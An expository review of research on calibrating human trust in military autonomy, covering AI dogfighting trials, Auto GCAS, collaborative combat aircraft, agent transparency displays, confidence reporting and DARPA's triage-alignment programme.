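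*Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, a SoarTech presentation (Taylor, 2022), defines overtrust and undertrust using a rule from the researchers Okamura and Yamada. The rule uses three probabilities: the AI's chance of success, the pilot's chance of success when flying by hand, and the pilot's estimate of the AI's chance. A pilot overtrusts the AI when they think it is the better flyer but it is the worse one, and undertrusts it when they think it is the worse flyer but it is the better one.

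Suppose a pilot would win 70 per cent of fights from a certain position and the AI would win 60 per cent. If the pilot believes the AI would win 80 per cent, the pilot overtrusts it and will wrongly leave it in control. If the AI would actually win 80 per cent and the pilot believes it would win 95 per cent, the estimate is still too high. Under the rule, however, this is not overtrust, because leaving the AI in control is the right decision. This makes the rule more practical than comparing trust with performance alone, though it would not identify a pilot whose overestimate has not yet led to a bad decision.

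The rule also leaves out the mission task. A pilot who flies slightly better than the AI may still be right to let it fly if taking over would mean neglecting the rest of the battle.

Using the rule in flight requires an estimate of how well the AI will do in the current fight. In a virtual-reality simulator, SoarTech tried showing pilots the AI's chance of winning in the next 30 seconds. Taylor reported that this estimate was difficult to compute and would be useful only if it was reliable. Pilots found a simpler indicator useful. It showed whether the AI classified its position as offensive, neutral or defensive.

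### Smith and Schnell's attention experiment

The most recent experiment from this line of work is Smith and Schnell (2026), *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, which DARPA partly funded through its Air Combat Evolution program. Kyle Smith works at Edwards Air Force Base in California, and Thomas Schnell directs Iowa's laboratory. They wanted to help pilots divide their attention well between monitoring the autonomy and other necessary work, without increasing the pilots' workload.

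Smith and Schnell's participants flew in live air combat manoeuvres with autonomous agents in simulated control of the aircraft. During the manoeuvres, they did non-flying tasks that were part of the combat scenario, both with and without a new "attention calibration system". Smith and Schnell measured their gaze, head position, workload, task performance and trust.

Overall task performance and trust rose with the system, and workload fell. The paper's abstract reports these effects but not their size. It describes a comparison of flying with and without the system, and mentions no change in the autonomy's reliability.

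Better performance with less effort is useful to a pilot who has to manage a battle, but the rise in trust is harder to interpret. It was an improvement if the participants had been checking a safe autopilot too often, but if the autopilot sometimes flew dangerously, trusting it more could have made them slower to notice. Participants who found the flight easier may also have rated everything about it more favourably, including the autonomy.

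To show that an attention system calibrates trust, an experiment would need to include both good and bad autonomy. These invented ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, illustrate possible results.

| | Trust in a reliable AI | Trust in an unreliable AI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attention system | 5.0 | 4.5 | 4.75 |
| A system that raises all trust | 6.0 | 5.5 | 5.75 |
| A system that improves calibration | 5.5 | 3.0 | 4.25 |

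In the last row, pilots distinguish much better between the two AIs, but their average trust is lower than without the system. Higher average trust is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for better calibration.

The programme kept using the L-29 for this kind of research. *USAF Test Pilot School and the Operator Performance Laboratory partner* (Kohler, 2024) describes a month in which two of the jets flew from Edwards, partly for a trust project called "Have Fortitude". Smith, then a test pilot and doctoral student at Iowa, took part in the deployment.

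### AI at the controls of an F-16

The AI did fly the aircraft itself in the programme's best-known flights. In September 2023 the X-62A, a heavily modified F-16 also known as VISTA, flew dogfights at Edwards against an ordinary F-16 flown by a human pilot. The team started with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose encounters in which the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots on board the X-62A could switch off the AI but never had to during the dogfights.

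That record is some evidence of how the AI behaved, but little evidence of trust. Safety pilots have to watch the AI and intervene if necessary, so leaving the switch alone does not mean they would have been willing to look away. The record is also short, with only 21 test flights, some of which may not have been dogfights. Even if they all were, the rule behind the 275 million miles would exclude only a takeover rate above about one flight in seven. The team also changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over those flights, so the later flights tested a slightly different system from the earlier ones.

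Officials told reporters that the AI had "performed well in general" but refused to say how many fights it had won, citing national security, according to Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*. The programme manager argued that asking who won missed much of what the team had tested. This is reasonable if the purpose was to fly the AI safely, but a pilot deciding whether to leave the AI in control would want to know how often it wins.

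Neither Breaking Defense nor Kohler's account of the flights reports any trust ratings or gaze data from the safety pilots. Public accounts of the Air Combat Evolution flights in which the AI actually had control contain almost nothing about trust. The program's detailed public trust measurements come from flights in which the AI's control was indirect or simulated.

Colonel James Valpiani, the school's commandant, also pointed out that there was no established way to certify an aircraft controlled by machine learning as safe to fly. Pilots usually get into an unfamiliar aircraft with some confidence because somebody has certified it, and at the time they had no such assurance about an AI pilot.

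### The system that pulls an F-16 out of a dive

Pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground. They may focus too closely on a target, lose track of which way is up, or lose consciousness in a hard turn. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, takes control when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. The Air Force introduced it into the F-16 fleet in September 2014.

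The system locates the aircraft on a stored terrain map and continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began to recover. As long as that path would clear the ground, the system does nothing. When almost no room is left, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up at about 5 g and returns control to the pilot. It waits this long because a competent pilot flying low on purpose would normally have pulled up by then. If it acted a second or two earlier, it would interrupt many safe manoeuvres.

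Pilots call these interruptions nuisances. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* ranks preventing nuisance warnings above recovering the aircraft. This ranking makes sense even for a system meant to prevent crashes, because pilots may switch the system off if it gives too many nuisance warnings.

Suppose that 100 pilots are about to hit the ground. A sensitive version of the system would save 99 per cent of those who had it on, but half the pilots have turned it off because it interrupted so many safe manoeuvres, so it saves about 50. A version that waits longer before intervening would save only 90 per cent of those who had it on, but 98 pilots have left it on, so it saves about 88. A former F-16 pilot recalls in Fighter Sweep, a military aviation website, that the F-16's older system, which only warned the pilot to pull up, gave some false alarms.

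While the Air Force was still preparing to field Auto GCAS, researchers studied how pilots came to trust it. Nhut Tan Ho of California State University, Northridge, led the 2012–2014 project, according to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems*. Ho, Skoog and colleagues based their case study on the experimental test pilots who had helped develop the system. These pilots' trust depended on a nuisance-free algorithm, recovery manoeuvres like those a pilot would choose, and training that demonstrated the system's reliability.

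Niedober, Cacanindin and colleagues (2014) looked at the same history from the engineers' side. They attributed the system's success to inventive solutions and close agreement between the engineers and test pilots. They also thought the design and testing had helped pilots to calibrate their trust. Joseph Lyons of the Air Force Research Laboratory worked on both papers. These explanations are plausible, but they come from people who helped to build the system, and there was no comparison with a similar system that pilots rejected.

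Later research questioned pilots in ordinary squadrons. An online survey of 142 operational fighter pilots linked trust in the system to the pilots' own characteristics, what they had learned about it and the situation, much as Hoff and Bashir's three layers would predict. *Examination of factors related to pilot acceptance behaviors* (2019), also with 142 F-16 pilots, found that those who considered the system useful were much more likely to use it. How easy they found it to use was moderately related to how useful they thought it was. Such correlations cannot establish which came first, since pilots may also come to find a system useful because they fly with it every day.

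Cases where the system saved a pilot are probably the most persuasive evidence for other pilots. By September 2016, two years after the system entered service, the Air Force had credited it with saving four lives, according to *Automation saves another pilot*, a report from AOPA, an American association of private pilots. One was a foreign student training in Arizona. The Air Force released the cockpit footage, so other pilots could see what the system had done.

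The count alone is an incomplete measure of trustworthiness. Investigators would also need the number of nuisance recoveries and the number of crashes that the system failed to prevent. They can collect all three, because they can usually tell from flight data whether the aircraft was heading for the ground.

### Why that trust may not carry over to an AI pilot

Auto GCAS has a single task, and everyone agrees on what counts as success. An AI in a dogfight, by contrast, chooses among many possible manoeuvres, and it may be impossible to tell whether a particular choice was right. If the AI turns left and wins, it might have won sooner by turning right. If the pilot sees it do something no instructor would teach, that may be a mistake or a better tactic.

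The qualities that make the AI valuable also make it hard to check. Javorsek said that rule-based autopilots are very predictable but incapable of novelty, while systems that learn entirely by trial and error are capable of novelty but very hard to explain. He favoured hybrids, in which rules guide some of what the AI has learned. The test pilots who trusted Auto GCAS, by contrast, wanted it to recover the aircraft as they would have done themselves.

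Pilots also rely on the two systems in different ways. A pilot who trusts Auto GCAS mostly leaves it on and continues to fly as before, and the system acts only if the pilot fails to avoid the ground. Trusting a dogfighting AI means handing over the flying and attending to something else, with the pilot as the backup. A bored or busy pilot is a worse backup than Auto GCAS, which checks the terrain many times a second.

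In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Air Force general Luke Cropsey argues for starting with narrow uses of AI, where operators still have a good sense of what the result should look like and can check the AI's work. Auto GCAS fits this description well. A dogfight fits it only partly, because a pilot can tell that the AI is about to hit the ground but not always that it has chosen a poor tactic.

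### Collaborative combat aircraft in 2026

The Air Force is now buying aircraft that will depend on this kind of trust. In June 2026 it awarded its first production contracts for collaborative combat aircraft to General Atomics and Anduril, as Scanlon (2026) reported in *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril*. It wants 500 of these aircraft ready for combat by 2032.

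Much of the public discussion of trust that year was about how to increase it. Stassis (2026), in *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations*, reported that Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, said simulations and exercises would be key to boosting trust between operators and the new aircraft. In September, Tucker (2026), in *Will airmen trust AI?*, wrote that making leaders and operators comfortable with AI agents would require new doctrine, training and permissions. Simulations and exercises can also lower trust if the aircraft perform badly, which would be just as useful to a pilot.

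The flight trials of 2026 mostly tested things other than pilots' trust. In February, one operator on the ground supervised General Atomics' YFQ-42A on a four-hour flight, according to *Sidekick autonomy software guides YFQ-42A test mission for CCA program* (Oxford, 2026). The report relies on Collins Aerospace, which makes the autonomy software. Shephard Media's *Industry makes strides on CCA programme* describes an exercise at Edwards in early April that dealt with operations and logistics.

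In July, Anduril's YFQ-44A flew from Creech Air Force Base in Nevada. Military Embedded Systems' *Semi-autonomous combat aircraft tested in U.S. Air Force distributed operations exercise* (2026) describes how airmen practised refuelling the aircraft, loading it with inert missiles and launching it again. The YFQ-44A also flew alongside crewed aircraft, and the Air Force's operational testers collected data. Stassis (2026) reports in *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s* that the Air Force had also recently begun piloted flights and autonomy tests with another group of modified F-16s.

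The trial closest to the intended use came in October, when the pilot of an F-22 fighter directed a single YFQ-44A in flight. The pilot gave broad tactical instructions, and the aircraft's software determined how to carry them out, including in simulated combat tasks. In ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*, Air Force leaders praise the speed of development and the advantage of such teams. The article gives no measure of the pilot's trust in the aircraft or of how often the pilot checked on it. The pilot also had fewer uncrewed aircraft to direct than Scielzo and Lin's simulator participants, who had four.

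By December, Cropsey was warning about pilots' workload. In Trevithick (2026), *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*, he says the mental load on operators is already overwhelming, and that information from uncrewed aircraft must reach pilots in a form that makes decisions largely intuitive. Overload would also make trust harder to measure with the methods used in the L-29. An overloaded pilot will check the uncrewed aircraft less often, and an eye tracker would record the same pattern for a pilot who trusts them.

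## Designing machines and displays so that trust matches performance

One of the main ways to match trust to performance is to make a machine more transparent, but an overloaded pilot has little attention to spare for explanations from an uncrewed aircraft. Designers can also have the machine indicate when it is likely to be wrong, respond to signs that its user trusts it too much or too little, or seem more or less human. Armies can change how soldiers train with the machine and which jobs they leave to it.

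### Three levels of transparency

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) sets out the Army Research Laboratory's model for deciding what a display should show. The model is adapted from Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which people perceive what is around them, understand what it means, and predict what will happen next. The first two sample displays below come from this paper, and the third comes from a later experiment with a simulated robotic squad member.

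| Level | What the operator learns | Sample display |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The machine's goal, current state and proposed action | A dashed line on a map for a proposed route, which becomes solid when the operator confirms it |
| 2 | Its reasons, and the limits it has to work within | Vehicle icons that are larger if the vehicle can arrive sooner and more solid if it suits the task |
| 3 | What it expects to happen, and how sure it is | Red blocks for the fuel or power a move will use, with faint blocks for what it might use |

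A display like this should improve trust by letting the operator check the machine's reasoning against what she knows. Suppose the software proposes sending a distant drone when another is much closer. If the map showed only the route, the operator might think the software had made a mistake. If the closer drone's icon is faint, she can see that the software has it recorded as lacking the right equipment. If she knows that somebody fitted the equipment that morning, she can tell that the software is wrong.

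Chen and colleagues did not think every display needs all three levels. An operator in a hurry might need only the proposed action and its likely result. They also warned that more information gives the operator more to read, although a machine can save her some effort by doing calculations for her. They stressed that "it is not expected that trust will increase with transparency", because people should trust an unreliable machine less when they can see clearly how it works.

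### The first experiments

*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, covers the first five studies on this topic. The study by Mercado and colleagues had the clearest results. Its participants supervised several uncrewed vehicles. For each mission, software recommended Plan A and offered Plan B as an alternative, and participants chose between them. Some displays showed only the plans. Others added the reasons for the recommendation, such as the vehicles' speed and coverage. The most detailed displays also included uncertainties, such as how fog would affect speed.

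| Display | Right recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 76% | 55% |
| Plans and reasons | 87% | 67% |
| Plans, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% |

Participants reported about the same workload and took about the same time to decide with all three displays. The reasons helped them judge both right and wrong recommendations, while the notes on uncertainty mainly helped them reject wrong ones. Participants trusted the software's recommendations more with the fullest display than with the plans alone.

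The displays may have helped more in the experiment than they would in the field, because the software's explanations always contained accurate information, even when it recommended the wrong plan. A real robot's explanation usually depends on the same sensors as its recommendation. If those sensors miss a roadblock, the robot's explanation for choosing that road won't mention it.

Other experiments found that extra information could undo the benefit. Julia Wright and colleagues had participants guide a convoy while software suggested route changes. Participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the software gave a reason, such as dense fog in the area. They accepted more wrong suggestions again when it also said how old the fog report was. A report's age is relevant, but participants may not have known how to use it.

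People in the convoy experiment reported the least trust when they used the display that best helped them avoid wrong suggestions, and the most when they used the one that added the report's age. Choosing a display by these ratings would therefore have led to the wrong choice. The differences were small and only one of the statistical tests found a pattern, so this is weak evidence.

In the experiment with the robotic squad member, Selkowitz and colleagues paused the simulation to ask participants what the robot was doing and why. Participants understood the robot's reasons and likely results best when the display included predictions. When the display also showed how uncertain those predictions were, understanding did not improve further, and its advantage over the simpler displays was no longer statistically significant.

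*Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017), a summary of the Army's research, reported that people's performance consistently improved as machines became more transparent. Bhaskara's review, published the same year, covered much of the same work but concluded more cautiously that giving the machine's reasons usually helped, while further information did not reliably help and sometimes made performance worse. The convoy results support Bhaskara's conclusion.

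### Later tests of explanations

Researchers in Australia have since tested transparency many times with a similar task. In one experiment, reported in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), 131 students chose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on each of 200 missions. They had up to 25 seconds to weigh travel time, fuel use and how easily an enemy could spot each vehicle, along with conditions such as rain. Software recommended one vehicle and was right 75 per cent of the time.

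In half the missions, the display showed only how much importance the software gave each factor. In the other half, it also showed the software's calculations as bar graphs. The graphs contained the software's errors, unlike the explanations in Mercado's experiment. If the software had overlooked the rain, for example, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not on the graph, so a careful participant could catch the mistake by comparing the two.

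Some participants also saw labels saying how confident the software was. These are the results for the 64 who did not:

| | Little explanation | Detailed explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 85% | 91% |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Right decisions per 100 missions | 81.8 | 86.5 |

With detailed explanations, participants made about five more right decisions per 100 missions, nearly all because they accepted more good advice. They also decided faster, reported slightly less workload and trusted the software more. But they still accepted about a quarter of its wrong recommendations. With little explanation, the software did not seem to help them, since they had chosen the right vehicle 84 per cent of the time in practice missions without it.

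Signal detection theory, a method for separating people's ability to tell two things apart from their preference for one answer, helps to explain why they caught no more errors. If H is the share of right recommendations a person accepts and F the share of wrong ones, then

- sensitivity, d′ = z(H) − z(F), and
- bias, c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A higher d′ means the person is better at telling good advice from bad. A negative c means they lean towards agreeing, whatever the advice.

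When these formulas are applied to the averages in the table, d′ rises from about 1.6 to 1.95 and c moves from −0.23 to −0.36. People got better at telling good advice from bad, but they also became more inclined to agree. If their bias had stayed the same, they would have rejected about 77 per cent of the wrong recommendations instead of 73, and accepted about 89 per cent of the right ones instead of 91.

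Leaning towards agreement was reasonable in this task. The software was usually right and every mistake counted equally, so the extra good advice people accepted slightly outweighed the errors they let through. Leaning the same way would be unwise if the software were recommending targets and one wrong acceptance could kill a family, while one wrong rejection only caused a delay of a few minutes.

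*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) pooled six experiments that used this task and found the same pattern. On average, detailed explanations made people faster, more trusting, better at telling good advice from bad, and more inclined to agree with the advice, but did not reliably increase the share of wrong advice that people rejected. In a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, greater transparency made people worse at rejecting wrong advice and worse at judging the advice overall.

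A likely reason is that people do not check the explanations closely. A graph of a wrong calculation can look much like a graph of a right one, and someone who only glances at it may trust the calculation because there is a graph. Consistent with this, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, found that detailed explanations helped people reject wrong advice when they knew the software was unreliable, but not when they knew it was highly reliable. So explanations may help least when a reliable machine makes a rare mistake, which is also when people least expect one.

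Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues thought people might read explanations more carefully if they had to ask for them. They tested this with 73 students in one experiment and 88 in another. Students asked for the detailed display on only about 40 per cent of missions, although there was no penalty for asking, and a third of the students either never asked or always did. Having the choice did not improve their decisions. In the first experiment, students asked more often when a mission looked difficult, but not noticeably more when a mistake would cost them more of their bonus. Soldiers risk much more than a bonus, and experts may use such displays differently from students with an hour's training.

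### Machines that report how sure they are

If people check explanations mainly when they expect a mistake, telling them when a mistake is likely could help. DARPA's Competency-Aware Machine Learning programme aimed to build systems that assess their own competence and report it to the people working with them. Such a scout robot might report "clear, 95 per cent sure" on a fine day and "clear, 70 per cent sure" in smoke.

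A machine's confidence figures are well calibrated if they match how often it is right, so that reports marked 90 per cent are correct 90 per cent of the time. To test this, engineers group the reports by stated confidence and compare each group with the results. If a robot marks 50 reports as 90 per cent certain and 40 are correct, its accuracy is 80 per cent and it is overconfident by 10 percentage points. Averaging these gaps over all the groups, with more weight for larger groups, gives a single measure of calibration error.

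Even a calibrated confidence figure is useful only if it changes with the conditions that make the robot fail. Suppose half of a robot's searches take place in smoke, and it is right 95 per cent of the time in clear air and 70 per cent in smoke. It could report "82.5 per cent sure" every time and be perfectly calibrated over all its searches, but the squad leader could not tell from that figure whether the robot was less reliable in the building in front of her.

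High confidence also takes many tests to verify. By the rule that gave 275 million miles for self-driving cars, a robot would have to make about 300 reports of "99 per cent sure" without an error before its testers could be confident that the true error rate was below 1 per cent. The result would hold only for conditions like those in the tests. If an enemy hangs a blanket that blocks body heat, the robot may make an error and still report the same confidence.

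Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft tested calibrated confidence with the other 67 students in their experiment. The software displayed "highly confident" on half the missions, when it was right 45 times out of 50, and "somewhat confident" on the other half, when it was right 30 times out of 50. The researchers told participants that the labels meant 90 and 60 per cent.

| Label | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Right decisions per 50 missions | If they had accepted everything |
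|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly confident | 91% | 64% | 44 | 45 |
| Somewhat confident | 87% | 74% | 41 | 30 |

Participants clearly used the labels, agreeing with the software more when the label showed high confidence and taking longer to decide when it showed less. But overall they did no better than participants without labels. The labels changed how willing people were to agree, but didn't make them better at telling good advice from bad. This result did not support the suggestion by Tatasciore and colleagues that a "somewhat confident" label might prompt people to read the detailed explanation at the right moment.

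The drop from 74 to 64 per cent is a side effect of accurate confidence reports. When a machine reports 90 per cent confidence, people have good reason to check less, so they catch fewer of the remaining errors. Participants in this experiment would have done slightly better by accepting every output with a high confidence rating. In battle, where some errors are much worse than others, a soldier may need to check the machine's output even when its reported confidence is high.

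An earlier study by McGuirl and Sarter had better results. Pilots had to deal with ice on their aircraft, and those who saw the system's current confidence were less likely to follow bad advice than those who knew only its overall reliability. But many of them rejected all low-confidence advice, including advice that was right.

The way a machine expresses its confidence can also change soldiers' decisions, even if the confidence itself stays the same. Chen and colleagues point out that a rise from 95 to 99 per cent looks small, but the same change expressed as odds, from 19 to 1 to 99 to 1, looks about five times better. The odds give the more accurate impression, because the machine's errors fall from 5 in 100 to 1 in 100. Chen and colleagues also advise showing military users the chance of success instead of the chance of failure, since people often take greater risks to avoid a loss.

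### Machines that adjust to the operator's trust

Displays and confidence labels treat every operator alike. A trust-adaptive machine would estimate how much a particular person trusts it and try to correct any mismatch. For a scout robot, the process might work like this:

1. The robot reports that a floor is clear.
2. The squad leader judges how well it has done, and her trust rises or falls.
3. She acts, perhaps by going in or by sending a soldier to check.
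4. A computer estimates her trust from the robot's record and her actions.
5. It compares the estimate with a target.
6. If her trust is too high, the display shows a warning or asks her to look at the camera feed. If it is too low, the display offers reasons or the robot's record in similar buildings.
7. The robot makes its next report, and the process starts again.

Williams and colleagues worked on the fourth step. They describe the supervisor and the robots as a loop in which each responds to the other, and they estimate trust with a rule that updates it after each report of performance:

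new trust = A × old trust + B × performance + G × conditions

A sets how much of the old trust carries over, B sets how strongly performance changes it, and G sets how much surrounding conditions matter. The numbers differ for good and bad performance, so trust can fall faster than it rises, as in Guo and Yang's model. Suppose a leader's trust is 60 per cent, A is 0.95 and conditions have no effect. If a success counts as +1 and B is 8, her trust rises to 65 per cent. If a failure counts as −1 and B is 15, it falls from 60 to 42 per cent.

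Fitting these numbers for each person takes many trust ratings, so Williams and colleagues grouped people who responded in similar ways. A machine could then use the nearest group's numbers for a new user. The researchers did not test what happens when a machine acts on the estimate.

The fifth step is the hardest because somebody has to choose the target level of trust. The natural target is the machine's real chance of being right, which the machine usually has to estimate too. Suppose the leader's trust is 80 per cent and the robot is right 70 per cent of the time in smoke. The display should lower her trust by 10 points. But if the robot has not detected the smoke, it will estimate its accuracy at 95 per cent, and the display will aim to raise her trust by 15 points. The system would then increase overtrust in the conditions where the robot is most likely to fail.

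Others might choose a target level of trust for different reasons. A commander short of soldiers may want those available to use the robot more, and its manufacturer may want fewer complaints. Even researchers who favour calibration sometimes set the target without measuring performance. Beltrão and colleagues decided in advance that people's general tendency to trust a technology should be "moderate-to-high". They applied this target to police facial recognition without testing how accurate it was. If the system often identified the wrong person, low trust would be correct.

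A robot could also influence trust through the order in which it does its tasks. If it searched the easiest buildings first, the squad would see a run of successes and trust it more by the time it reached the harder ones. That could help a squad that undertrusts a good robot. But the early successes would be weak evidence of how it performs in difficult buildings, so the squad might rely on it most just as its accuracy fell.

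Operators may also read a display differently once they know it adapts to them. A squad leader who knows that her tablet shows fewer warnings when it classifies her as too cautious can no longer take the absence of a warning as a sign of safety. Designers could avoid this by giving everyone the same information about danger and adapting only its timing or prominence. Smith and Schnell's attention system has a similar aim, since it is meant to improve where pilots look.

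### Human-like machines and the language of teams

Designers can give a machine a voice, a face or a name, and armies can call it a teammate. According to Johnson (2024), in *Is there a Human in the Machine?*, pilots and drones work together best when the pilots can anticipate what the drones will do, and human-like signals can help because people already know how to read them. Johnson also cites studies in which human-like digital assistants seemed more intelligent and credible than others.

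Making a machine seem more intelligent helps only if people had underestimated it, and superficial features easily sway people's estimates. *Building Appropriate Trust in Human-Robot Teams* (Ososky, Schuster and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which people thought a robot that spoke Chinese knew more about Chinese landmarks than one that spoke English. In another, people judged robotic vehicles with arms to be more intelligent than those without. If soldiers think the same way, they may expect a scout robot with an arm to be better at spotting a gunman than one without an arm, even if both have the same camera.

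Some human-like behaviour carries information. If a robot turns its head towards whatever it is scanning, a soldier can see which corner it has missed. Tatasciore and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Carter, Loft and Visser whose title states that meaningful communication, but not superficial human likeness, helps people calibrate their trust.

Another risk is that soldiers become attached to their robots. Ososky and colleagues repeat a story from the Iraq war about a soldier who ran across a battlefield under machine-gun fire to rescue his robot. Armies buy such robots partly to spare soldiers that kind of danger. The story doesn't show that a human-like design caused his attachment, since people also see personality in robot vacuum cleaners and automatic doors.

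Johnson worries that soldiers might care more about protecting an AI teammate than about the people they are fighting, and might feel less responsible when a human-like machine makes a mistake. These concerns are a reason to test soldiers' reactions, but they rest partly on research into civilian chatbots and don't show how soldiers actually behave.

Calling a robot a teammate can also create false expectations. A human scout told to check a building for gunmen will probably mention a gas leak, but a robot built to find people may not report it. A soldier who thinks of the robot as a scout may take "clear" to mean "safe", when it means only that the robot found nobody.

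### Training people to expect failures

Ososky and colleagues argue that robots do not have to be perfectly reliable if people can understand and predict how they behave. This mattered in practice in 2013, because soldiers had to work with unreliable robots or none at all. A review they cite found that military and similar ground robots ran for only 6 to 20 hours between failures.

People react badly to failures they do not understand. In an experiment by Wiegmann, Rich and Zhang, one group used a diagnostic aid that was right every time at first, then only 80 per cent of the time. After the change, they rated its reliability lower than did a group whose aid had been right 80 per cent of the time from the start. Ososky and colleagues suggest that this was partly because nobody had told the first group why the aid had changed.

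In a study of service robots, people rated a robot lower after it made a mistake, but the drop was smaller if they had heard about its limitations beforehand. As with the apologies in Kox's experiments, a smaller drop does not in itself mean that trust matches performance better. To improve that match, a warning has to be specific enough to show people when to check the robot.

In the Australian experiments, general warnings did not stop students from accepting about a quarter of the software's wrong recommendations. The students knew from their training that the software was sometimes wrong, and they found out after every mission whether it had been.

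Soldiers may not see any failures in training unless their instructors arrange them. If a robot is right 95 per cent of the time, a soldier who practises with it on ten buildings has a 60 per cent chance of seeing no mistakes. She could finish the course believing the robot is always right. Instructors can prevent this by filling a building with smoke and hiding somebody inside, so that soldiers see the robot fail and understand why.

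People also need time to learn to use a transparent display. In the second experiment by Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, the detailed display made no measurable difference in the first 50 missions. By the last 50, people with it were better at telling good advice from bad than people without it. Short experiments may therefore underestimate how much such displays can help trained soldiers.

### Designing who depends on whom

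Matthew Johnson and Jeffrey Bradshaw, who study teamwork between people and robots, argue that designers should work out who depends on whom for what, instead of designing for trust. The idea is to divide a job into parts and ask who can do each part, who can help or check, and what they need from each other. For the scout robot, the answers might look like this:

| Part of the search | The robot | The soldier | What the design needs |
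|---|---|---|---|
| Driving to the building | Can do it alone | Can take over | A simple way to steer by hand |
| Finding people in clear air | Usually right | Can check the camera feed | A picture of each room it has searched |
| Finding people in smoke | Often wrong | Has to look for herself | A smoke detector that stops it from reporting "clear" |
| Deciding whether to enter | Cannot do it | Decides | The time and coverage of the last search |

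This changes what soldiers rely on the robot for without first trying to change how they feel about it. If the robot never reports "clear" in smoke, a squad leader who overtrusts it cannot act on a false report. A leader who undertrusts it can still use the pictures it collects without relying on its assessment of them.

Ososky and colleagues similarly argue that trust is appropriate when people use a robot for the parts of a job it does better or more safely and do the rest themselves. They add that a robot that does a task badly may still be the best choice if a person would do it worse. For example, a robot that disarms only some of the bombs it is sent to may be a better choice than a soldier.

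The approach depends on knowing how well the robot performs each part of the job, which takes at least as much testing as producing a good confidence figure. It can also fail if conditions change. For example, if the smoke detector breaks, the robot will report "clear" in smoke again, and soldiers who have learned that it never reports "clear" in smoke may be less likely to check. The approach does not remove the need for trust either, because a squad leader with no time to look at the pictures still has to decide whether to rely on the robot's report.

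## Matching an AI's priorities to its user: the battlefield triage experiments

People agree on what a good building search is, so designers can divide one between a robot and a soldier. There is less agreement about triage, or deciding which casualties to treat first. Two medics can assess every wound the same way and still disagree, because one wants to save as many lives as possible and the other wants to treat the worst injured first.

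DARPA set up the In the Moment programme to study AI that makes battlefield triage decisions. Engineers normally test an AI against answers that people agree are right, but DARPA (2022) pointed out when it announced the programme that they can't do this where experts disagree. The programme therefore tests whether people delegate more readily to a decision-maker that shares their priorities. Its researchers call this similarity "alignment".

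In *DARPA’s In the Moment (ITM) Program*, programme manager Turek (2024) defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate difficult decisions to an algorithm. Like Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's definition, this makes trust an intention rather than an attitude. Turek adds that AI researchers often try to explain trust through technical measures such as error rate, whereas In the Moment focuses on human characteristics such as values and risk tolerance.

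### Measuring a medic's priorities

Researchers first measure how much weight a medic gives to particular considerations, which they call attributes. They have used different attributes in different experiments.

| Attribute | What a person with a high score tends to do |
|---|---|
| Merit focus | Put patients who caused the harm behind those who did not |
| Affiliation focus | Put members of their own unit first |
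| Personal safety | Protect themselves when triage becomes dangerous |
| Search or stay | Look for more casualties instead of treating the ones they have found |
| Quantity of life | Save as many people as possible |
| Quality of life | Favour patients who are likely to function well afterwards |

*Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) measured quantity and quality of life with written scenarios, each containing a series of decisions. In one decision, the participant sees two casualties and chooses among five courses of action. Cohn and colleagues estimated that an accurate profile would take 30 to 50 decisions per person in each scenario. They used fewer and smoothed each person's answers into a curve showing how likely that person is to make each kind of choice.

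They then compared the person's curve with the AI's, using a measure called Jensen–Shannon divergence. If p and q are the probabilities that the person and the AI make a certain choice, and m is the average of p and q, the divergence is

½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m),

where Σ means adding up over all the choices. It is 0 when the two patterns are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common.

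If a medic favours saving more people in 80 per cent of her decisions, an AI that does so in 70 per cent has a divergence from her of about 0.01, and one that does so in 20 per cent has a divergence of about 0.28. Divergence compares only how often each makes that choice overall, so if the medic and the AI both favour saving more people 80 per cent of the time, their divergence is zero, even though they could disagree in up to 40 per cent of cases.

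People may also choose differently on paper than when treating real casualties. DARPA's *In the Moment* describes virtual reality as a way to recreate some of the pressures of real decisions. *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, a set of slides by McVay, de Visser and colleagues on the programme's evaluation team, reports that medics' written answers predicted what they did in virtual reality, including the order in which they treated patients and whom they evacuated. The slides do not give the size of these effects.

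### Giving an AI the same priorities

Some of the programme's AIs are language models, which engineers can steer with written instructions. In *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024) wrote 62 triage scenarios covering six attributes. They told each model what an attribute meant and whether to score high or low on it. They asked for five answers under the target instruction and five under its opposite, and counted each answer under the opposite instruction as a vote against the option it chose.

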